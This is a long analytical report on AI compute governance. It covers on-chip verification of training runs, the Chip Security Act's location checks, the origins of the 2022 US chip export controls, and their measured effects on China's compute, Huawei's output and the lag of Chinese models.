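Under Shavit's scheme, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights. The firmware computes a hash of the snapshot, a short code that would almost certainly change if any of the weights did, and stores the hash or sends it to a server the inspectors trust. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the training data, the settings and the full snapshots.

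Inspectors later choose a sample of chips and read their logs. The developer has to match each hash in the logs to a declared run. The inspectors then start from one snapshot, repeat the training on the recorded data, and check that they reach the next snapshot, allowing for small rounding differences. If the hashes match and the repeated training reproduces the snapshots, the inspectors have good evidence of what those chips were training and how much compute it took.

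Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction f of a company's chips took part in an undeclared run and the inspectors pick s chips at random, their chance of picking at least one of those chips is:

1 − (1 − f)^s

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 5,000 of them, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days at 40% of their peak speed. A sample of only 60 chips would include at least one of the 5,000 about 95% of the time:

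1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

To have the same chance of detecting an undeclared run on 500 chips, the inspectors would need to sample about 600 chips. This calculation assumes that they can reach every chip the company owns and that the logs are intact. They would therefore need a registry that lists those chips before they could rely on the sampling.

Repeating even one per cent of a 10^26 FLOP training run would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 29 days at 40% of their peak speed. The inspectors also need the developer's weights and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can confirm a calculation without revealing its contents, but Shavit judged them too inefficient at this scale. He suggested using a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, and left the design of secure and efficient protocols to future work.

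Secure enclaves might eventually allow some of this checking with less disclosure. But at the time of the work Ansari reviews, the H100's enclave did not support jobs spread across several GPUs, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

### Chips outside the system

All of these checks apply to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into keeping known chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under supervision, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. In making their case for the other two, they assume a strict regime in which inspectors work inside data centres and can shut the centres down, and they set aside the legal and diplomatic obstacles to it.

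Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, largely by their cooling equipment. Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, 29 days to reach 10^25 and three days to reach 10^24, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. Satellite searches are thus some help in enforcing today's American threshold of 10^26, but very little help with the lower limits sought by the people most worried about AI. Sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can reveal smaller sites, although smaller sites also leave fewer traces for these methods to pick up.

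### Why governments held back

The mechanisms for verifying training are unfinished. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full set of on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work had begun in January 2027, the controls would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking may have spread to more countries by then, in which case a small group of governments could no longer require such chips.

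Legislators also gave nobody a strong reason to finish the work. The EU's guidelines accept a developer's own estimate of its training compute. That is a reasonable starting point for companies under European or Californian law, whose employees might expose a false figure. Rival governments would have much less reason to believe each other's figures, but they have not agreed on any limit to verify.

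Industry opposition delayed location checks on chips more than unfinished engineering or cost did. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* set out a range of checks that could be in place in about a year. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and other trade groups asked Congress to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements and to commission a review of their feasibility first. In March 2026 the SIA called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

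Nvidia, a member of the SIA, seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster said company representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and had nothing in writing, but his account is believable because Nvidia had already demonstrated location software to customers in late 2025.

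The companies' commercial worry is easier to defend than their technical one. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as "backdoors", hidden ways for Americans to enter secure systems. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches" that could turn them off remotely. Timing checks need neither, but customers may still wonder what else the software does, and some proposals for chips that stop without a licence would give a foreign government the power to disable them. Publishing the design of the security processor, as some researchers recommend, would let customers inspect it.

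### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest the United States has come to requiring any of these mechanisms. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version on 15 May with Foster and six other members from both parties. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. It also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Its sponsors presented tracking as a way to relax other rules, since the government could approve larger shipments to more countries if it could check where the chips were.

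The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a later text on 28 June. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region and by company:

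- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a reliable company, usually American, that all its chips are accounted for
- timing checks through a trusted server
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country

The second option lets a large American cloud company comply largely by vouching for itself, although it must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. The first option is weak because it requires only "regular" inspections, or "periodic" ones in the bill's wording. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and Commerce could fix the problem when it writes the rules.

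The June text also authorises, but does not require, Commerce to keep a registry of exported chips with the location and current user of each. IAPS had recommended combining a registry with location checks, because a check that places a chip in Malaysia is much more useful to an official who knows where the chip is supposed to be.

Other provisions address the industry's objections. The text does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, a kill switch, or a feature that disables a chip outside a certain area. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions. The committee's version had required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". In June this became "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that Commerce would make, which gives more discretion to a department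 that had been approving large chip sales to China.

The June text also set longer deadlines. If it became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and finish them by the end of 2027. Commerce would complete a first study of stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could take two more years to require them.

Political pressure increased in November 2026. Lau and colleagues attribute a new push in Congress to a scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had been accused of diverting Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software.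 The software checks the identity and location of chips for BIS audits.

Until then the software had been mostly voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia had required it only of cloud companies in that region that wanted official partner status. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, which also includes other companies' products. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in keeping its customers, had not announced any penalty for those who failed to comply.

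The act was one of the three measures that Tim Scott cleared for the defence bill on 3 December. Eastland reports that the measures had undergone "minimal changes" and that the act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The June text is only a guide to what the law might require until negotiators publish the final wording and Congress passes the bill.

### What a location check leaves out

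The act's supporters do not claim that it would verify training. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that backs it, reassures chip owners that timing checks would not reveal what models their chips are training or what data they are processing. That protects privacy, but it also means BIS could not use the checks to find out who is using the chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The November 2026 rule on remote access depends on this difference, so BIS would still have to rely on data centres to identify their customers.

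The June text excludes chips in the United States, where American developers do much of their largest training. The act would therefore do little to help verify the compute figures they report under California's law or the AI Act.

For chips abroad, the most a location check could offer is an upper limit. Suppose it confirmed that a data centre had held 5,000 H200s, and no other AI chips, for 90 days. At their full 16-bit speed, they could have performed at most:

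5,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

An inspector could conclude that nobody had trained a model above the American threshold there in those 90 days, at least with 16-bit arithmetic. But the chips might have been used to train a model with almost four times the compute of the European threshold, or only to answer customers' questions. To tell which, the inspector would need the owner's records and some way to test them, such as the logs Shavit proposed.

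## Judging whether the early proposals caused the 2022 export controls

Governments have made little use of the proposed technical checks on chips, but in October 2022 the United States adopted export controls much like those that researchers had recommended a year or two earlier. Showing that the research produced the controls takes more than this similarity, because that conclusion combines three claims that each need different evidence.

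The most modest claim is that the 2022 controls resembled the proposals, which anyone can check by comparing the texts. A stronger claim is that officials drew on the proposals. Evidence for this would be that an official had written one of the proposals or said that an idea came from one. The strongest claim is that the controls would not have happened without the proposals. Judging it requires estimating what the government would have done anyway, given its other reasons for acting and the internal opposition.

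### From research centres to the White House

Several officials who worked on the controls came from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, or from NSCAI, the congressional AI commission. The table below draws on The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), for which reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, and on the Carnegie Endowment's history of Biden's China policy (2026). The National Security Council is the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy.

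| Official | Earlier work | Post under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET | Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, shared between the National Security Council and the White House science office |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET researcher | The council's senior director for technology and national security |
| Chris McGuire | The AI commission's director of research | The council's technology staff |
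| Saif Khan | Co-author of CSET's 2020 equipment plan | National Security Council or science office |
| Ben Buchanan | Author of CSET's paper on the "AI triad" | National Security Council or science office |

All five had joined the administration by 2021. Chhabra still held the same post a week before the rule came out, according to the Brookings Institution's transcript of a public event, *Global China* (2022).

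The Wire China reports that members of this group were told to start work on equipment controls as early as the transition, before Biden took office. By the summer of 2021, the council's technology staff had set out their approach in a strategy paper, which a committee of cabinet-level officials approved. An initial plan was ready late that year, and Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. He and McGuire led the search for points in the chip supply chain that the United States could block and the legal powers it could use. CSET had published the same kind of analysis.

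The technology staff also shared the main premise of compute governance. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so that a small early restriction would have a large effect later. This assumption is stronger than the scaling laws support, but it explains why they were in a hurry.

However, the controls departed in part from the papers these officials had written. Khan had argued in 2020 for continuing to sell chips to civilian buyers in China so that the country would stay dependent on imports. He then helped design controls that denied those buyers the best AI chips. Inside the administration, the Treasury argued for keeping China dependent. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, doubted that the United States could slow China's progress for long and expected a ban to encourage Chinese chipmaking.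 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had similar views. Biden sided with the National Security Council, so former CSET staff prevailed with a policy that went against one of CSET's main arguments.

The administration's hiring of the researchers is also ambiguous evidence of their influence, because an administration that already wanted to restrict China's chip industry would likely hire people who had studied how to do it. The early instructions suggest that someone senior wanted equipment controls before the researchers started work. But the researchers may have persuaded the administration to add controls on AI chips, which The Wire China describes as an extension of the equipment plan.

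### What officials said they wanted

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known explanation for the rule three weeks before BIS announced it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. This goal was more ambitious than the two-generation lead the AI commission had recommended the year before.

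Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, took questions about the rule at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on 27 October 2022. According to the transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (CNAS, 2022), he said that the government acted "purely" for national security and was not trying to destroy China's economy. He mentioned precision-guided weapons, radar, and the use of AI to suppress China's own population. When a questioner suggested that the rule might hurt China's economy more than its military, Estevez replied that such effects could be a consideration but that national security would override them.

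The government's written justification for the 2022 controls, as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*, says that China was developing some of the world's fastest supercomputers, planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, and was using these systems for military planning and autonomous weapons. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer interviewed in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, found nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic motive.

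Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, told The Wire China that the military explanation for the controls was "a nice lie" and that they were about ordinary commercial uses of AI. Ball did not work on the 2022 rule, so this is his interpretation. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, which they expected to transform economies as well as warfare. The military reasons they gave publicly were probably sincere but incomplete.

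These explanations have little to do with the fear that AI might escape human control. Berglas and Branwen had considered restraints that would apply everywhere, but the October rule left American laboratories free to train whatever they liked and made it harder for Chinese competitors to keep up.

In a 2025 interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said that the original aim had been to avoid giving a competitor something it could use against the United States, and that large language models later changed officials' thinking about what to restrict. He said he took existential risks from AI seriously but found them "too imponderable" at the moment and concentrated on more concrete problems. An interview given three years after the rule is weaker evidence than a document from 2022, but this one is consistent with what he and Estevez said at the time.

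### Other reasons for acting

The United States had already learned how much Chinese companies depended on its technology. In April 2018, BIS banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks, and President Trump had the ban lifted that summer. The first restrictions on Huawei, in 2019, did much less damage because suppliers could argue that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. The Trump administration closed that gap in 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. It also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to block sales of ASML's best machines.

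These measures gave the Biden administration legal tools it could extend to all of China. McGuire told The Wire China that his circle had seen a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown the government had the regulatory tools to cut China off. His account is valuable because he worked on both the commission's proposals and the government's policy, and he doesn't give the proposals all the credit.

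The US attitude towards China had changed even earlier. Phenomenal World (2025) dates the change to the 2017 National Security Strategy, the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat.

Concern about Chinese supercomputers also predates the proposals. BIS restricted sales to military supercomputer centres in 2015, several years before CSET existed. By 2022, according to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports described China using supercomputers and AI to develop stealth and hypersonic weapons and to try to break the most secure American encryption. This concern explains the rule's separate controls on supercomputers better than any of the published proposals do.

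The rule departed most from the proposals by covering every Chinese buyer. A good explanation for this is military-civil fusion, China's policy of tying commercial technology companies to the armed forces. CSIS gave this explanation at the time, and Sullivan gave it again in 2025.

Another possible cause is the news in July 2022 that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips, two generations beyond what many people thought it could do. nhac.vn's *The United States–China 'tech war'* says this reportedly prompted the rule. The news may have made officials more anxious to act, but it cannot have been the origin of the plan, because it came about a year after the White House strategy paper and months after Biden had approved the controls.

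The crisis over Taiwan and Nvidia's new H100 chip help explain why the rule came out in autumn 2022. China held large military exercises around the island after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited that August, and one official told the Carnegie Endowment that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. Estevez, however, said the rule came out then because BIS had finished writing it.

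The Wire China reports that US plans for export controls on China first influenced the controls on Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, it says, Sullivan asked why the United States wouldn't do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may also have contributed to the 2022 controls on China, since Sullivan's speech praised the export controls that followed the invasion.

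### The dispute over donors

A year after the controls, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico charged that the network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse ahead of other problems, and that this might benefit AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, linked OpenAI and Anthropic to the foundation and called the influence covert.

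The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected the charge of effective altruist influence in government to export controls. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and some of its members and donors prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. The newspaper pointed out that effective altruists and national security hawks tend to support export controls, so it is difficult to tell whether an adviser supported them to prevent an AI catastrophe or to protect national security.

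According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute, ran the fellowship. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon defended its work, saying it helps government offices and technical experts find each other, and repeated someone's comparison of it to a dating app.

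The fellows supported by Open Philanthropy's initial grant of almost $3 million did not originate the 2022 chip controls, because they started that year, after the White House had already settled on its approach. They may have influenced later AI policy.

CSET is a harder case for the defenders. The Chronicle of Philanthropy names Open Philanthropy as its main funder, and people from CSET held central posts while the government was preparing the controls. A donor can affect policy without dictating anyone's conclusions, by paying for expertise that few others fund and that the government may later hire. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that council staff used informal channels to leading AI laboratories when they assessed the risks. Those laboratories stood to gain if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but that isn't evidence of what advice they gave.

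The 2022 rule does not fit well with the claim that a network steered the government towards its donors' concerns. CSET published its recommendations, and the administration rejected its advice to keep selling chips to civilian buyers. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department supported the controls for their own reasons. The AI commission, which Congress had created, also recommended strict equipment controls. The commission was not wholly independent of CSET, because Matheny was one of its fifteen members. Donor money probably helped produce the expertise behind the controls, but there is little evidence that it motivated the government to adopt them.

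### How far each claim holds

The 2022 export controls closely resembled the 2020 and 2021 proposals in using the few chokepoints in the chip supply chain. They were also fairly similar in their treatment of advanced Chinese factories, but differed sharply on chips. They had much less in common with the older proposals to slow AI everywhere, which also targeted compute but for a different purpose.

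Officials almost certainly drew on work done at CSET and the AI commission, because some of them had done it themselves. The evidence of influence is stronger here than for the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the 2023 executive order. The Wire China's account does not trace the controls to Branwen or Hwang, and any influence they had was indirect.

Even without the proposals, the United States would probably have restricted China's chip industry further. The Trump administration had begun to do so, the Pentagon was worried about China's military progress, and Republicans in Congress wanted to go further than Biden did. A ban on selling advanced AI chips to any Chinese buyer was less certain. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US trade representative's office resisted the more aggressive restrictions, and without specialist staff to argue for them, the restrictions might have been narrower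 or come later.

Events in 2025 provide a rough test of how much that staff mattered. President Trump fired the National Security Council's senior director for technology in April, and his administration later closed the whole technology directorate. That summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. This is consistent with the idea that broad chip controls needed committed experts inside the White House. But the new president was also more willing to trade the controls for other things, so we can't separate the experts' influence from his. The 2022 chip ban plausibly depended on people from CSET and the commission, but nobody has shown that it depended on their papers.

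## Judging what the controls and thresholds achieved

By late 2026 the American chip controls were four years old, and the European training threshold had applied for more than a year. BIS had wanted to limit China's military use of advanced chips, and the White House had wanted as large a technological lead as possible. The thresholds were meant to help governments learn who was training very large models and how carefully. A rule succeeds only if things turn out better than they would have without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. American companies would have bought far more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls, and some AI companies were publishing safety tests before any law required it.

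### China's share of AI compute

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from about 5% to 14%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, lower than in earlier years. That figure covers chips that mainland companies bought legally, including Huawei's, but leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production to estimate that, since 2022, about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

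ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds smuggled and rented chips to those that Chinese companies bought or made legally. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This unit rates each chip by its speed relative to an H100. The estimate is 14% of the world total of about 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%. Google alone had about 5 million, by Epoch AI's count.

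Part of this gap would exist even without the controls, because Chinese companies have much less money to spend on compute. The United States has about 12 times as much private investment as China, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*, and Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. But Chinese companies clearly wanted more compute than they could get. By May 2026, suppliers had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China. If all of those chips were at least as fast as an H200, they would have more than doubled the stock in ChinaTalk's estimate.

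These shares are a poor measure of military use. The armed forces probably need far fewer chips than an internet company with hundreds of millions of users, and Beijing can give them priority for any chips in the country. China could have a tenth of the world's AI compute and still supply its military well. The controls may have raised the military's costs, but showing that would require evidence from the weapons programmes.

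### Huawei's output and its need for foreign memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster ones. In H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's chips would therefore provide just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimate. If suppliers had delivered all the chips BIS had approved for China by May 2026, those chips would have provided about as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for the year.

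Epoch AI built its estimate largely from the memory available to Huawei, which limits how many chips the company can finish.

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The exact mix is uncertain, but the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations. Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The tightest limit on Chinese AI chips was therefore the HBM control, which BIS added two years after its first rule, and the delay gave buyers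 time to stock up.

SMIC's factories are a constraint too. TSMC reportedly made many of the processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon) for Huawei's best chip of 2025. For the next generation, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. It probably did so to get more working dies from each wafer, because the share without a defect falls exponentially as dies get larger:

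share of good dies ≈ e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

If SMIC's process left an average of one defect in every 500 square millimetres, about 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones.

AEI's estimate that China could make millions of high-end processors in 2026 is compatible with Epoch AI's much lower figure for Huawei. AEI estimated how many processors China's lithography machines could produce, but a processor is of little use for AI without suitable memory. Epoch AI's figure also covers only Huawei, and other Chinese companies design AI chips too.

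The available evidence suggests that Chinese developers are short of good chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his problem is chip bans, not money. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which says that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

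### How far Chinese models lag

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than you would expect from the hardware figures. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when no leading model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to have the higher score instead of just being statistically level.

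This comparison is between open and closed models, but in this period it is close to a comparison between China and the United States. The highest-scoring open model in Epoch AI's data was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also scored slightly higher than Alibaba's best closed model.

Government testers have also measured the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results for cyberattack skills in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across several fields in April, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

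| Test | Model | Lag behind the leading closed or American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Best open model each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, several fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |

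AISI sums up its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This range is a little generous to DeepSeek, because V4 Pro did worse in the main network simulation than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. That simulation is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders.

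The gap may be larger than Epoch AI's figure. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and companies do not always release their best closed models.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI argued the opposite, that China had caught up. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that only the two newest American models ranked above K3 on one independent index. But the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation, which would make sense if K3 had learned from American models that refuse many requests for cyberattacks.

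### Why a large compute gap produces a short lag

When AI improves quickly, even a large difference in compute amounts to only a few months. Suppose two countries use the same methods and train models in proportion to their total compute. The one with less compute reaches each level later, by:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10% make the compute ratio 7.2. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves three- to sixfold, effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold:

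ln 7.2 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.73 years, or about 9 months

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.58 years, or about 7 months

CAISI's figure of eight months falls within this range. The match may be partly luck, because the formula treats each country as a single developer, but the formula does show that a lag of less than a year is not evidence that the compute gap has closed.

A single training run also needs only a small part of a country's compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train V4 Pro. About 3,100 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that in 90 days, and that many chips is roughly 0.1% of the Chinese stock in ChinaTalk's estimate. Export controls would have to be extremely tight to keep a well-funded company from acquiring them.

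Developers behind the frontier can save further compute by copying published methods or distilling stronger models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Training Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI calls speculative.

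The chip shortage probably does more to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek still uses Western hardware to generate most of its output. It also reports that Chinese companies process requests in large batches to get more out of their chips, which can make each user wait longer.

Sullivan's goal was the largest possible lead, and the controls came closer to it in hardware than in models. Epoch AI measured an average open-model lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag has grown slightly on Epoch AI's measure and shrunk on AISI's. Neither trend is clear evidence that the controls have pushed Chinese models further behind.

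### Khan and Flynn's forecast after six years

The main forecast Khan and Flynn made in 2020 depended on a policy that governments never fully adopted, so it is harder to judge than other parts of their argument.

| Expectation in 2020 | What it depended on | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of world chipmaking capacity falls from 15.2% to 10.6%, and its quality-adjusted share from 3% to 0.2% | The allies withhold immersion lithography and servicing | Condition not met, and SMIC still makes advanced chips |
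| Chinese factories cannot go beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future | The Netherlands withholds EUV machines | Condition met, and the forecast has largely held |
| China has little prospect of making all its own equipment | None | Right so far |
| Banning chip sales encourages Chinese replacements | Broad limits on chip exports | Huawei became China's largest source of AI compute |

China kept importing the immersion lithography machines that the first forecast assumed the allies would withhold, and SMIC now mass-produces chips with a 7-nanometre-class process. The forecast was therefore no guide to the effects of the weaker controls that governments chose, though we can't tell from this whether stricter controls would have closed the factories.

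The EUV forecast held up much better. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser. TSMC reached 7 nanometres in 2018 and 5 nanometres in 2020, so SMIC is roughly six to eight years behind. In 2020, Khan and Flynn estimated that it was about five years behind.

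Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade, because Chinese toolmakers probably won't have advanced lithography machines ready until after 2030. The Dutch refusal to export EUV machines, the oldest and simplest of the equipment controls, is therefore one of the most successful. It predates the rules of October 2022, so little of its success is due to them.

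### Whether the controls sped up Chinese substitution

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. When Khan and Flynn wrote, its government was aiming for chip independence by 2030. In 2017 it adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its recent National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, worth about $138 billion according to King's College London, also invests in semiconductors.

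Government money could not make Chinese companies want Huawei's chips, but they began to buy more of them when Nvidia's were unavailable. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute in the year to April 2026. Epoch AI attributes this to the American restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, which interrupted the company's official sales. Having more customers also helps Huawei improve its software.

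When American restrictions eased, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives, the Institute for Progress (IFP) reports. By then the government was willing to force buyers to switch to Chinese chips whether or not the United States sold its own. It might have been less willing if Washington had not already shown that it could cut off supplies at any time.

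The controls probably sped up demand for Chinese chips, while limits on equipment and memory held back their supply. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is projected to expand its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Epoch AI. The timing is consistent with a response to the 2024 controls, but the existing shortage and government support gave CXMT reasons to expand anyway.

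China's effort to replace foreign chips has not yet made Huawei a match for Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's whole memory industry grows faster than analysts expect, Huawei would make the equivalent of only 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most 18% of what it estimates Nvidia will make in 2028. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the controls should stay because Huawei is so weak. He helped design them, but Epoch AI's figures support his view of Huawei. They also weaken the case for selling Nvidia chips to China to stop Huawei from taking over the market, since Huawei can't make enough chips to do so.

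### Retaliation and lost sales

Khan warned in 2021 that China might respond to controls by restricting rare earths. According to SemiAnalysis, China cut off supplies of rare-earth minerals and magnets in response to American restrictions. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to China to restart China's shipments.

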